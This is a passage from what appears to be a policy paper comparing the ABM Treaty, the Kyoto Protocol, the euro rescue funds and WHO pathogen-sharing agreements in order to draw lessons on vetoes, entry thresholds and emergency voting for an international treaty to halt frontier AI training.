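A halt treaty that copied Statement D would apply the strict default at the wrong stage. A missile defence protects a country only after years of construction. In 1987 Weinberger's planned first phase consisted of 60 orbiting "garages" full of interceptors, and he did not expect it before 1993. An AI model may be dangerous as soon as its training ends, and its owner can copy it onto chips that are already running. A halt treaty would therefore have to forbid training above some modest scale with any method it did not name, until both sides had agreed on limits. This would also block some harmless research.

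The comparison also fails because AI development is harder to observe. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites and other national means of observation, and forbade the parties to interfere with them. A missile test crosses hundreds of kilometres of sky, whereas a new training method may be only a software change inside an existing data centre, and the other government might first learn of it from the finished model. Inspectors who counted chips would miss it unless they could also see what the chips were running. The difference is one of degree, since early laser research also took place indoors, and Weinberger thought that further prohibitions would almost certainly be unverifiable.

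Secrecy would also weaken the pressures that held the United States back in the 1980s. McFarlane announced his reading on television, so allies and senators could object before anyone ran a test. They could not object to a reading that a company adopted secretly. SDI also needed public money, so Congress could stop a test by declining to pay for it. A company that trains models with its own revenue can continue until Congress passes a law against it. China has no legislature that could openly refuse its leaders funds.

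The strength of each veto would also depend on the notice period for withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if a state outside the treaty began to catch up. If either country could leave that quickly, neither Washington nor Beijing could demand much in return for consenting to a rule on the new method. A longer notice period would strengthen each veto, but it would also bind both countries for longer while an outsider caught up.

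## The Kyoto Protocol: unfinished rules and the states needed for ratification

The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so each was indispensable from the start. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 1997, had no indispensable party until 2001, when the United States rejected it and one of the remaining countries became indispensable. Governments had still not settled several of the main rules by then.

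### What governments fixed and what they postponed

The Protocol gave each industrial country an emission target for the years 2008 to 2012, as a percentage of its emissions in 1990. The figure was 92% for the European Union, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan and Canada, 100% for Russia and 108% for Australia. A country with a 94% target that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 could emit 470 million tonnes over the five years. It could emit more if it earned credits from forests or bought permits from another country, so how strict the targets were depended on the rules for both.

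UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its Third Session* (1998), which contains the Protocol's text, shows how much was left unfinished. The Protocol counted the planting and clearing of forests since 1990, but left governments to decide later whether a country could also earn credit for managing its existing forests and farm soils. Governments also had to write the rules for trading permits and a procedure for countries that missed their targets. Any procedure with binding consequences would need an amendment.

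If governments never agreed on the open terms, countries would get no credit for existing forests, a strict default, and would face no binding penalty for missing their targets, a lenient one. These defaults mattered little until the treaty entered into force, because a government that disliked the emerging rules could decline to ratify. Failure to agree on any open term could therefore leave no treaty at all.

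### How one exit made other states indispensable

The Protocol would enter into force once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together accounted for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The official table in the conference report gives the United States 36.1% of those emissions, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5%, Canada 3.3% and Australia 2.1%.

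While every country was still a possible member, blocking the treaty took more than 45% of the emissions, and no country had that much. The countries other than the United States held 63.9%, so they could go ahead without it, though only if almost all of them ratified. The table therefore does not support the claim in Dessai (2001), *The climate regime from The Hague to Marrakech*, that the United States had a de facto veto.

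In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four senators that he opposed the Protocol because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. Australia was the first country to adopt the same position.

| Countries staying out | Share still available | Share needed to block | Countries able to block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | more than 45% | none |
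| United States | 63.9% | more than 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | more than 6.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |

After the United States withdrew, Japan fell just short of the share of emissions it needed to block the treaty alone. A partner with Denmark's 0.4% would have been enough, and Australia, which refused to ratify, had more than that. The entry condition had also become much harder to meet, because the treaty still required 55% of the original emissions total, which was now 86% of what remained, or 89% without Australia.

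The table in the report lists only the 34 countries that had filed their first national reports by the day of adoption. Ukraine had a target but is not among them, so its ratification would count towards the 55 countries but not the 55%.

The fifteen members of the European Union held 24.2%, so as a bloc they were even harder to replace than Russia. But their environment ministers had pledged to pursue ratification with or without the United States, so they could not credibly threaten to stay out. A European delegation went to Moscow and Tokyo to ask for support. The Japanese government backed the Protocol but stressed that American participation was important.

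### The forest credits of 2001

Governments had already disagreed over forests at a conference in The Hague in November 2000. According to Dessai, American negotiators said they had accepted their 7% cut in 1997 on condition that they could make full use of the forest provisions. They claimed credit for 300 million tonnes of carbon a year for managing existing forests, which equals 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about three times the cut the United States had promised. Canada and Japan took a similar position. The EU wanted tight limits on forest credits and wanted countries to meet at least half of their obligations at home rather than through trading and foreign projects. The talks collapsed over these and other disputes.

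Governments reached a deal in Bonn eight months later, without the United States, and turned it into legal text in Marrakesh in November 2001. The deal left out the EU's limit on trading. According to den Elzen and de Moor (2001), in *The Bonn Agreement and Marrakesh Accords*, industrial countries could exchange permits freely. The conference also capped the credits each country could receive for managing its forests.

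UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) states the ceilings in tonnes of carbon. The following figures convert them to carbon dioxide, at about 3.67 tonnes for each tonne of carbon.

| Country | Cut required from 1990 | Ceiling, million tonnes of carbon a year | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Share of 1990 carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6% | 13.00 | 47.7 | 4.1% |
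| Canada | 6% | 12.00 | 44.0 | 9.6% |
| Russia, first figure | 0% | 17.63 | 64.6 | 2.7% |
| Russia, final figure | 0% | 33.00 | 121.0 | 5.1% |
| Germany | 8% | 1.24 | 4.5 | 0.4% |

Japan, Canada and Russia received forest-credit ceilings totalling 58 million of the roughly 70 million tonnes of carbon available to all countries. A country could claim credit only for carbon its managed forests had absorbed. If we count carbon dioxide alone, Japan's ceiling could cover about two thirds of its required cut and Canada's more than all of it. Zhang (2015) concluded from data for 2008 and 2009 that forest credits might meet most of Japan's target.

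According to the decision, the conference arrived at the numbers by discounting forest growth by 85%, to exclude growth with other causes such as the age of the trees, and applying a 3% cap. It also considered "national circumstances", including how much effort a country would need to meet its target. The decision does not specify what the cap is 3% of. If it is 3% of a country's base-year emissions, then the figures for Japan and Canada and the final figure for Russia all seem to exceed it. Considering effort also favours countries that find their targets hard to meet, as one would expect from Harstad's models of climate treaties.

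The text does not mention any promise to ratify in return. Japan and Canada both ratified in 2002, and the United Nations says the Marrakesh rules led to later ratifications in general. The timing and the arithmetic make it reasonable to infer that the two countries received their credits in exchange for ratifying, but they do not prove it.

### Russia's gains after Bonn

The Bonn deal in July set Russia's ceiling at 17.63 million tonnes. By November the conference had raised it to 33 million. UNFCCC's *Activités de gestion des forêts* records that it did so after considering a submission from Russia. Any country could ask for a new figure based on its own data, so the increase followed a proper procedure, and it may also have had a good technical case. But Russia's forests had hardly changed in those four months. Russia could still block the treaty, and it got the conference to reopen a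 term that had been closed in July.

The extra credits were probably worth less to Russia than they appear. Its emissions had fallen by about 30% during the 1990s, as Soviet industry collapsed, so it already had a large surplus of permits to sell. Den Elzen and de Moor estimated that the new credits would increase the surplus on the market by about 5% and lower the permit price from $10 to $9 per tonne of carbon. If the sellers had sold everything at once, they would have earned about 5% less than without the new credits. They could earn more by holding permits back for later years, and the extra credits also gave some insurance against rapid growth at home.

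President Putin announced in April 2002 that Russia would soon move ahead on the Protocol, and in September his prime minister promised ratification, but it took another two years. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, argue that Putin kept the outcome uncertain to obtain inducements from the countries that had already ratified.

The EU was then negotiating the terms on which it would support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It wanted Russia to raise its low domestic gas price, which it regarded as a hidden subsidy to Russian industry. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that Russia ratify the Protocol and accept higher gas prices in exchange for EU support. Russia obtained better terms. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that on 21 May the EU signed an agreement backing Russia's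 entry and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels. Russia also won extra time to open its telephone market and to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory, according to a press analysis on European Sources Online.

Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. He denied that the two matters were linked, but said that the EU "has met us halfway in talks over the WTO" and that this could only help (Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid*). He said he could not guarantee the result because parliament had to ratify (Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004)). His party dominated parliament, so its approval was mostly a formality. Russia ratified in November, and the Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

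The two concessions and their timing are on record, but Henry and Sundstrom note that neither side ever acknowledged a formal exchange. The evidence for an informal exchange is still strong. In the same month, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Russia's envoy to the EU, had said that ratification depended on Russia's interests being met in other areas, such as the WTO. Alexander Golub, an economist at the American group Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU gave way on gas prices. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* cites Aleksei Kokorin of the World Wildlife Fund as saying that Russia's economics ministry had wanted to use the Protocol as a bargaining chip for WTO entry.

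Some of the delay may have come from sincere doubt about whether Russia's economy could grow under the treaty. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, calculated that the target would limit Russian growth to 1.25% a year. Economists at Environmental Defense replied that Russia could double its output by 2012 and still emit only 86% of what the treaty allowed. Henry and Sundstrom count Putin's concern for his standing in Europe as a main reason for ratifying, but it cannot explain the wait because it was as strong in 2002 as in 2004.

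The American exit also strengthened Russia's bargaining position by making its threat to stay out more believable. The exit removed the largest buyer of permits, and estimates of Russia's yearly income from selling them fell from $4–35 billion to $0.15–2 billion. Russia therefore had much less to gain from the treaty just as the other parties came to need its ratification.

### Would these states have demanded as much in 1997?

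Some of them did. Russia had insisted on 1990 as its base year although its emissions had since dropped sharply. By 2000 the gap had reached about 30%, which would be worth roughly 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly six times Russia's final forest ceiling. Australia obtained a target of 108% of its base-year emissions and a rule that let it add emissions from land clearing to that base year. Den Elzen and de Moor calculate that the target and the rule together allowed it to emit about 126% of its 1990 level. No country could have blocked entry into force alone at that time, but negotiators needed each country to accept its own target, which gave these countries enough leverage to win such terms.

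The American claim at The Hague supports the same conclusion. If governments accepted their targets partly because they expected generous forest credits, a treaty that ruled out those credits in 1997 would probably have had weaker targets instead. However, the claim was convenient for the United States in 2000, and the Protocol does not make the targets conditional on such credits.

Postponement did change which governments took part in settling the forest rules. Japan and Canada failed to get their way in 2000 and largely succeeded in 2001. One explanation is that the other governments now needed them to ratify. But the American exit had also made the concession much easier to grant, because the EU could allow Japan and Canada 25 million tonnes of carbon between them without facing an American claim for 300 million. Canada's case favours this second explanation, since it could not block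 the treaty alone even after Australia's refusal, yet its ceiling was far larger relative to its emissions than Japan's or Russia's. But Canada and Japan together could have blocked the treaty, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Russia used the entry condition to get the WTO deal, not the postponement of the rules. Governments had finished the rulebook in November 2001, two and a half years before the deal, so Russia had no open term left to exploit. If negotiators had written every rule in full in 1997 and the United States had then left, Russia could have made the same demand.

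The open terms may even have saved the treaty. It allowed governments to adopt amendments only at a meeting of the parties, and the first would be held after the treaty entered into force. In 2001, therefore, they could not loosen Japan's target without negotiating a new agreement. But the forest rules were still open, so governments could use them to make the treaty easier for Japan to comply with without changing its target.

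### What the concessions cost

Den Elzen and De Moor later estimated, in *Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement*, that the forest decisions would leave the emissions of industrial countries other than the United States about 0.5% below base-year levels, instead of more than 4% below. The fall is still more than 4% if we count all the carbon that forests absorb. But despite the discount, countries could earn some of their credits from trees that would have grown anyway, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. The American withdrawal did far more damage than the forest decisions.

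Refusing Russia the extra credits risked losing its ratification, without which the treaty would not enter into force. In the main scenario of their 2001 report, the Protocol with the extra credits would reduce emissions by 115 million tonnes of carbon a year compared with no treaty. Without them, the reduction would be 130 million tonnes if Russia still ratified and zero if it did not. On these figures, conceding was the better choice if it raised the chance of Russian ratification from, say, 80% to more than 90%. An 80% chance of 130 million tonnes and a 90% chance of 115 million tonnes both give an expected reduction of about 104 million tonnes.

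This calculation assumes that no further concessions would follow. The EU made another in 2004, and governments that expect a second demand should value the first concession less. The main scenario also assumes fast economic growth. If growth were slower, surplus permits could cover every country's needs, and the treaty would barely reduce emissions in its first period. Governments would then have gained a working system of reporting and trading, with the chance to set tighter targets later.

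A country that ratified could still leave by giving a year's notice once the Protocol had been in force there for three years. Canada, which had received the most generous forest ceiling for its size, gave notice in December 2011.

### Entry conditions for a halt

Suppose a halt treaty can enter into force only once states with 75% of the world's AI chips have ratified it, and a state with 20% refuses to ratify. The remaining states hold 80%, so any one of them with more than 5% can now block the treaty. A drafter who looked only at the original shares would miss this, because a state would appear to need more than 25% to block the treaty alone.

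One remedy is to recalculate the threshold when a state formally refuses to join. Under this rule, the Kyoto Protocol would have needed 55% of the 63.9% that remained, or 35.1%. The EU, Japan and Canada together held 36.1% and could have brought it into force without Russia. The halt treaty could also let its minor duties begin with fewer members.

A recalculated threshold, like a change in voting rules, would do little about a state whose chips could defeat the halt. Governments would still have to bargain with that state, and they would be in a better position to do so before the crisis, when they could still wait for years, as the EU waited for Russia.

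## The euro rescue funds: from unanimity to an emergency majority

The other Kyoto parties could wait more than two years for Russia. In 2011 the euro states also needed the consent of two small members, but they had weeks at most to get it because a debt crisis was spreading through the currency area.

### Why one member could stop the rescue

In May 2010 the euro states lent money to Greece, which could no longer borrow on reasonable terms. Fearing that other members would soon need help, they set up a temporary fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), which would borrow on the markets and lend to members in trouble. Each member guaranteed a share of the fund's debts, and every guarantor that voted had to approve each rescue. *Early days EFSF and its doubters*, part of the official history of the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the permanent fund that followed, explains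 that the richer members would not have accepted a fund without this veto.

By the autumn of 2011 the EFSF could lend barely €200 billion and had committed most of it to Ireland and Portugal, according to EUbusiness. The governments had agreed to raise their guarantees from €440 billion to €780 billion. Under the amended agreement (EFSF, 2011), they would guarantee up to €1.65 for every euro of new bonds, to reassure investors. Greece, Ireland and Portugal were receiving aid and would not guarantee new bonds. Without their shares (listed on berthub.eu), the guarantees came to €726 billion, enough to support €440 billion of lending.

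The agreement let the guarantees begin once states with 90% of the total had confirmed them, so a small state could not delay the start. But the enlargement changed the obligations of all 17 members, and each had to approve it.

### Slovakia's two votes

Slovakia voted last. Its guarantee would rise from €4.4 billion to €7.7 billion, about 1% of the total. Prime Minister Iveta Radičová's coalition held 79 of the 150 seats in parliament, and she needed 76 votes. One coalition partner, Freedom and Solidarity, refused to make Slovaks guarantee the debts of richer countries. The main opposition party, Smer, supported the enlargement but wanted to bring down the government, as OSW's *Slovakia* explains. Its leader, Robert Fico, said before the vote that it was "high time for new elections", according to DW.

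Radičová made the decision a vote of confidence, hoping to make her coalition partner support it. On 11 October 2011 only 55 deputies voted for the enlargement. Nine voted against it and 60, mostly from Smer, abstained, while Freedom and Solidarity's 21 deputies took no part, according to The Slovak Spectator (2011). The defeat brought down the government. The next day the coalition parties promised Smer an election in March 2012, and on 13 October parliament approved the enlargement by 114 votes to 30. The new terms took effect five days later.

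Smer got the election it wanted, and Radičová's government lost it. Freedom and Solidarity lost both the argument over the fund and its place in government. Slovakia as a state gained nothing, because it gave the full guarantee and the other members made no concession. The episode alarmed those members and delayed them by two days.

The bargain was therefore domestic, but Slovakia's veto over enlarging the fund probably led Radičová to concede more. If states providing 90% of the guarantees could have enlarged the fund, a delay in Bratislava would have mattered much less, and she would have been under less pressure to accept Smer's terms. Even then, Smer might eventually have brought down the divided coalition.

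The other governments could do very little, because they could offer Slovakia money or an exemption, but Smer wanted an election, which only Slovak politicians could give it. The presidents of the European Council and the Commission appealed to the Slovak parties to put short-term politics aside. A party to a halt treaty might withhold its consent because of a domestic dispute that no foreign concession could settle.

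### Finland's collateral

In Finland's April 2011 election, the True Finns, a party hostile to the rescues, won 19% of the vote, and the new government told the other euro states it would not join further rescues without collateral. In July the euro leaders agreed to allow collateral for loans to Greece "where appropriate", but did not specify when it would be appropriate. On 16 August, Greek Reporter's *Greece confirms deal with Finland on collateral for aid* (2011) described a deal under which Greece would deposit cash with the Finnish state.

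Two days later Austria, the Netherlands and Slovakia said they wanted collateral too, according to Fox Business' *EU Commission*. Finland's demand was affordable only if nobody copied it. Suppose a lender providing 2% of a €100 billion loan asks for cash worth 40% of its share. The borrower sets aside €0.8 billion. If every lender asks for 40%, the borrower sets aside €40 billion and has only €60 billion left to spend. Other members objected, and by 26 August Finland had abandoned the deal, as Rettman reported.

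On 3 October the finance ministers offered collateral to every euro state, but on unattractive terms. A state that took it had to pay its capital into the planned permanent fund at once instead of over five years, and would receive a smaller share of the EFSF's profits. If Greece defaulted, the state would not receive the collateral until the loans matured, 20 to 30 years later, according to EUbusiness. Only Finland accepted, and the Irish finance minister, Michael Noonan, said "there didn't seem to be anybody bidding for it today" (The Irish Times, *Finland secures revised deal*).

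The Finnish government could tell voters that it had kept its promise, though an analyst told EUbusiness that Finland would lose money whatever Greece did. Finland's paid-in capital was €1.44 billion, or about €290 million a year over five years. Paying it early turned out to be a smaller sacrifice than it had seemed, because the euro states later decided to speed up everyone's payments and finish by 2014. The other states obtained Finland's consent to the second Greek rescue without a rush of demands for collateral.

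Drafters of a halt treaty could use the same device against a demand that others might copy. If a state wanted an exemption for a research centre, the treaty could offer the exemption to every state in return for more intrusive inspections. Only states that badly needed the exemption would accept those terms. This works only when a few such exemptions are tolerable, which would not be true of exemptions for very large training runs.

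Finland used its position again in 2012, when Spain needed help for its banks. Finland Abroad's *Main features of the Finnish collateral* describes collateral worth 40% of Finland's exposure, which a fund financed by Spanish banks would provide before Spain drew any money. The loan began under the EFSF, where Finland still had a veto.

### Who lost a veto under the permanent fund

In July 2011 the finance ministers signed a treaty for a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which also required unanimity to grant aid. France and Germany proposed majority voting in early December, and the leaders agreed on 9 December to add it for emergencies. A Commission official who had helped draft the treaty recalled in the ESM's *Meeting at the opera* that it took "several attempts" to remove the unanimity rule. The governments signed the revised treaty in February 2012.

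Article 4(4) of the *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2012) lets finance ministers grant aid with 85% of the votes cast, instead of unanimously, if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability. Aghion and Bolton analysed this kind of arrangement for start-ups, where control shifts when a defined event occurs. As in the oil-sharing treaty, an official finding changes how many states it takes to block a measure.

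Each member state's voting share matches its share of the capital. If every member votes, a state needs more than 15% of the votes to block emergency aid alone, and only three states currently hold that much.

| State | Share of votes | Can block ordinary aid alone | Can block emergency aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.5% | yes | yes |
| France | 19.9% | yes | yes |
| Italy | 17.5% | yes | yes |
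| Spain | 11.6% | yes | no |
| Netherlands | 5.6% | yes | no |
| Finland | 1.8% | yes | no |
| Slovakia | 1.0% | yes | no |

The other 14 members lost their vetoes over emergency aid. Finland, the Netherlands and Austria, which were among the more reluctant lenders, together hold 10.1% of the votes, too few to block it. Spain and Belgium could block it together, with 15.02%. In July 2012 Herman Van Rompuy, the president of the European Council, welcomed a procedure under which "individual countries cannot block decisions", according to investingLive's *Van Rompuy says individual states can't block ESM decisions* (2012). Each of the three largest countries could still do so.

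Small states may have kept another way to block aid. Two thirds of the members must be present for every decision, and the treaty makes no exception for emergencies. With 21 members, at least 14 must attend, so on a literal reading the eight smallest could prevent a vote by staying away, although they hold only 2.6% of the capital. A halt treaty that copied the majority rule would need a more carefully drafted attendance rule.

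The treaty also assigns a residual decision right. Ministers can take "any other necessary decision not explicitly provided for" with 80% of the votes cast. At current voting shares, Germany can block such a decision alone, while France falls just short. Ministers cannot use this clause to increase the fund's capital or change the list of ways it may lend, because those decisions require unanimity.

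### The Finnish constitutional objection

Finland's finance minister, Jutta Urpilainen, rejected the Franco-German proposal on 7 December, according to EUobserver's *Finland objects to loss of veto over EU bail-outs*. The next day the Finnish parliament's constitutional committee found the proposed 85% rule incompatible with Finnish law. Kerppola (2011) reported that some experts doubted the committee's finding, because Finland had accepted majority decisions at the International Monetary Fund. Approval seemed to require two thirds of the parliament, and Urpilainen's party was reluctant. Prime Minister Jyrki Katainen said Finland had to find a way to stay in the permanent fund, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Finland jeopardizes bailout process* (2011).

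By June 2012 the committee had accepted the rule and concluded that a simple majority in parliament was enough. Its opinion, *Grundlagsutskottets utlåtande 13/2012 rd* (Finnish Parliament, 2012), gives several reasons. The treaty defined the emergency precisely and allowed the majority to decide only on aid. The majority could not raise Finland's maximum liability of €12.58 billion, because any increase in capital required unanimity. Whenever ministers used the emergency procedure, the fund also had to put money into a special reserve against losses on the resulting loan.

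The special reserve only partly protects an outvoted state. It makes the fund less likely to have to ask members for more money, but it is drawn from the fund's existing reserves or paid-in capital, some of which belongs to that state. Ministers need unanimity to cancel the special reserve, so Finland kept the power to block its removal, but the treaty does not fix its size.

Three committee members from the True Finns dissented and wanted a two-thirds vote. They expected the emergency procedure to be used before long. In Estonia, the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws are constitutional, argued that the procedure violated the constitution, according to IOI. Estonia still joined the fund.

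### An emergency vote that nobody had used

The euro states had not used the emergency majority procedure by the time the ESM's official history appeared, around 2019. Perhaps the possibility of being outvoted made small states more willing to agree. In July 2012, when Finland was resisting purchases of other members' debt, Agence Europe's *Finnish opposition will not veto ESM debt purchase* pointed out that the new fund could proceed despite Finland's opposition. But Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, suggested in the history that consensus still mattered because voters accept a rescue more readily when every member supports it, which could also explain why the procedure went unused.

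The members have since shown some confidence in the rule. According to the ESM, they chose the same 85% exception for planned loans to the fund for failing banks, where officials should normally decide within 12 hours. A proposal published by the Eerste Kamer would have made 85% the ordinary rule for aid, but the members did not go that far.

Changing the treaty itself still requires every member's consent. Italy refused to ratify a later reform, and Eunews reported that its partners were unhappy and felt held to ransom. The governments had dropped the unanimity requirement for emergency aid before the first version of the treaty entered into force. If they had waited until afterwards, Finland could have blocked the change or demanded concessions in return.

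### Could governments accept such a rule before an AI crisis?

The dates suggest that governments accepted majority voting because they had seen the problems unanimity caused. In July 2011 they signed a treaty that kept unanimity, and they gave it up in December, after the Finnish and Slovak episodes. The evidence isn't conclusive, since critics had attacked unanimity before those episodes and markets were putting heavy pressure on governments by the end of the year. France and Germany also proposed a rule that left their own vetoes intact.

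Negotiators of an AI halt would have had no such experience. They could rehearse an emergency in which one small party withholds its consent, but an exercise would probably persuade fewer ministers than a falling bond market. They might do better to keep unanimity for the first few years and set a date in the treaty for emergency majority voting to begin. A government may accept losing its veto more easily if the loss is some years away. But if a crisis came before that date, unanimity would still apply, and the governments might not get a second attempt as the euro states did.

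Finland's parliament accepted majority voting once the treaty limited what the majority could do to Finland. A halt treaty could set similar limits. An emergency majority could lower the compute cap only within an agreed range and extend the halt only up to a maximum length, and anything beyond that would require unanimity. The treaty could also set aside money in advance to compensate outvoted states.

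The rule would do less to limit the vetoes of the largest AI powers. Suppose votes depended on shares of the world's AI chips, and one state held 50%, another held 20%, and twenty others split the rest equally. An 85% rule would remove the twenty small states' vetoes but leave the two large ones. A 75% rule would also remove the second state's veto, but the first could still block any decision that needed a majority.

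Schäuble said he could not have supported the ESM without a German veto, because German taxpayers provided 27% of its paid-in capital. The governments of leading AI powers would probably insist on a veto too, and a treaty without them might achieve little. But Germany was protecting itself against paying for other countries' debts, whereas a leading AI power could use its veto to let its own companies keep training.

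Outvoting even a small state would also be harder in a halt. When euro ministers outvote Finland, the fund already holds Finland's paid-in capital and can lend without further action by the Finnish government. A halt would still depend on the outvoted government to act.

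## Virus sharing and the Pandemic Agreement: the hardest term left to an annex

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending influenza samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The virus was H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infected people but killed most of the Indonesians known to have caught it, and scientists feared that it would start to spread from person to person. No vote could have given the WHO those samples, whereas the other members of the euro rescue fund could lend Finland's capital against Finland's wishes once the fund held it.

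### Indonesia's refusal

National laboratories had long sent influenza samples free of charge to a WHO-coordinated network, whose main laboratories studied them and passed suitable viruses to vaccine manufacturers. Indonesia objected after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, wanted a say in who used the samples and a claim on the vaccines made from them.

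Influenza viruses mutate, so scientists need fresh samples to match vaccines to the current strain and to see whether a bird virus is adapting to people. By then Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, and nobody else could take samples from its hospitals. This gave Indonesia bargaining power, but it would have lost that power if the virus had begun to spread abroad, because any country with patients could then have supplied samples. It also lost control of each sample it shared, because the recipient could grow more of the virus.

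The refusal looked like hold-up to wealthy governments, since they had built their pandemic plans around free sharing. Indonesia had reason to fear hold-up too. Suppose a country spends 10 on the clinics and laboratories that find a new virus, and a sample is worth 60 to a vaccine manufacturer. If they bargain before the handover and split the value equally, the country receives 30 and nets 20. If they bargain afterwards, the manufacturer already has the sample and can refuse to pay, so the country loses 10. Countries also look for viruses to protect their own people, but they have less reason to look hard if they expect to get nothing for their samples.

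Indonesia's fairness argument didn't depend on its bargaining power. Its people were dying of the disease, its farmers were losing their poultry, and its health workers found the cases. It gave the samples away for everyone's safety, yet companies could patent and sell what they made from them. Manufacturers could produce only a few hundred million doses of influenza vaccine a year for more than six billion people, and some wealthy countries had already reserved their supply. Indonesians could therefore provide the virus and still be the last to get the vaccine because they lacked money, however much they needed it. Under this system, poor countries were expected to contribute to the common good without payment, but companies were not. Indonesia also appealed to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises each state's sovereignty over its genetic resources.

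Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, and produced no vaccine. That is a serious objection to withholding samples, but it doesn't address Indonesia's complaint about who gets the doses. WHO's members began negotiating over both virus sharing and access to vaccines in 2007. They had not finished when an H1N1 influenza pandemic began in 2009, and wealthy countries bought most of the early vaccine, much as Indonesia had predicted.

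### Contracts signed before a pandemic

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework unanimously on 24 May 2011, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Any company or institute outside the network that receives such a virus from one of the network's laboratories must sign an agreement with WHO, and manufacturers must also commit to provide something in return. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* gives the number of signatories in each category.

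| Recipient | What it must promise | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and antiviral manufacturers | At least two of six options | 15 |
| Manufacturers of diagnostic kits and similar products | One of six options | 2 |
| Universities, research institutes and others | Nothing, though 29 have offered a contribution | 76 |

A vaccine manufacturer can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. It can also donate or reserve antiviral medicines, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The 10% is not fixed, because a footnote in WHO's published model contract allows a range of 5% to 20%. KEI (2023), a non-profit that works on access to medicines, noted that the signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers generally combine donated and reserved doses.

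WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, along with up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If manufacturers made 2 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO could claim about 220 million of them for countries that had no contracts of their own.

The model contract also leaves liability, duration, termination and force majeure (the events that excuse a party from performing) "to be agreed". But WHO and the company have to settle these points when they sign, not during a pandemic. The contract leaves the delivery timetable open too, but assigns WHO to set it in coordination with the company and after consulting an advisory group. Disputes that the parties can't resolve by negotiation go to binding arbitration. The two sides review each manufacturer's contract at least every four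 years and renegotiate it if circumstances have changed.

The supply promises are untested because they fall due only in an influenza pandemic, and there has been none since 2009. COVID-19 came from a coronavirus, which the framework does not cover. The yearly payment from manufacturers that use the laboratory network, currently $28 million according to WHO's *Influenza*, has worked so far. Most of it pays for laboratories and preparation in countries where these are weak. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, called the framework the world's "first and only functioning" system of its kind, a description that so far fits the payments but not the supply promises.

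WHO's contracts bind companies, but a government that wants the doses for its own population can stop them at the border. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2021, India restricted vaccine exports from the Serum Institute, the manufacturer on which the international programme supplying vaccines to poorer countries relied most.

### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

After COVID-19, governments wanted a similar bargain for other diseases. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted the Pandemic Agreement. According to Munoz Tellez (2025) of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Article 12 requires each participating manufacturer in a pandemic emergency to donate at least 10% of its vaccines, treatments and tests to WHO as it produces them and to reserve up to another 10% at affordable prices. The members left the rest of the system for pathogen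 access and benefit sharing to an annex.

The 20% applies only to the output of "participating" companies. If those companies make half of the world's vaccine, 20% of their output is only 10% of the total. The annex has to settle what makes a company take part, and therefore how much vaccine the 20% provides.

Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted its annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), from the Geneva Graduate Institute, calls this uncommon in international law. Governments could sign and ratify the Kyoto Protocol while they were still writing its rules on forests and emissions trading.

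The negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May, with the annex still unfinished, they asked for more time (WHO, 2026). According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, negotiators argued for nearly a whole day over whether the new mandate should mention the contracts with manufacturers. Later that month the Assembly extended the talks to May 2027.

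Two outbreaks occurred during the negotiations. The Independent Panel's *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) lists a hantavirus outbreak linked to a ship in late April and an Ebola outbreak that WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. The Assembly postponed the annex within days of that declaration. Neither outbreak was a pandemic, but the postponement supports Fearon's point that a common danger may not be enough to end the bargaining.

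The eighth round of talks, in September, ended without consensus. After the ninth, which closed on 13 November, the co-chairs reported significant progress on both access and benefits. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists further sessions in January, February and March. The target is still May 2027.

### When a company becomes bound

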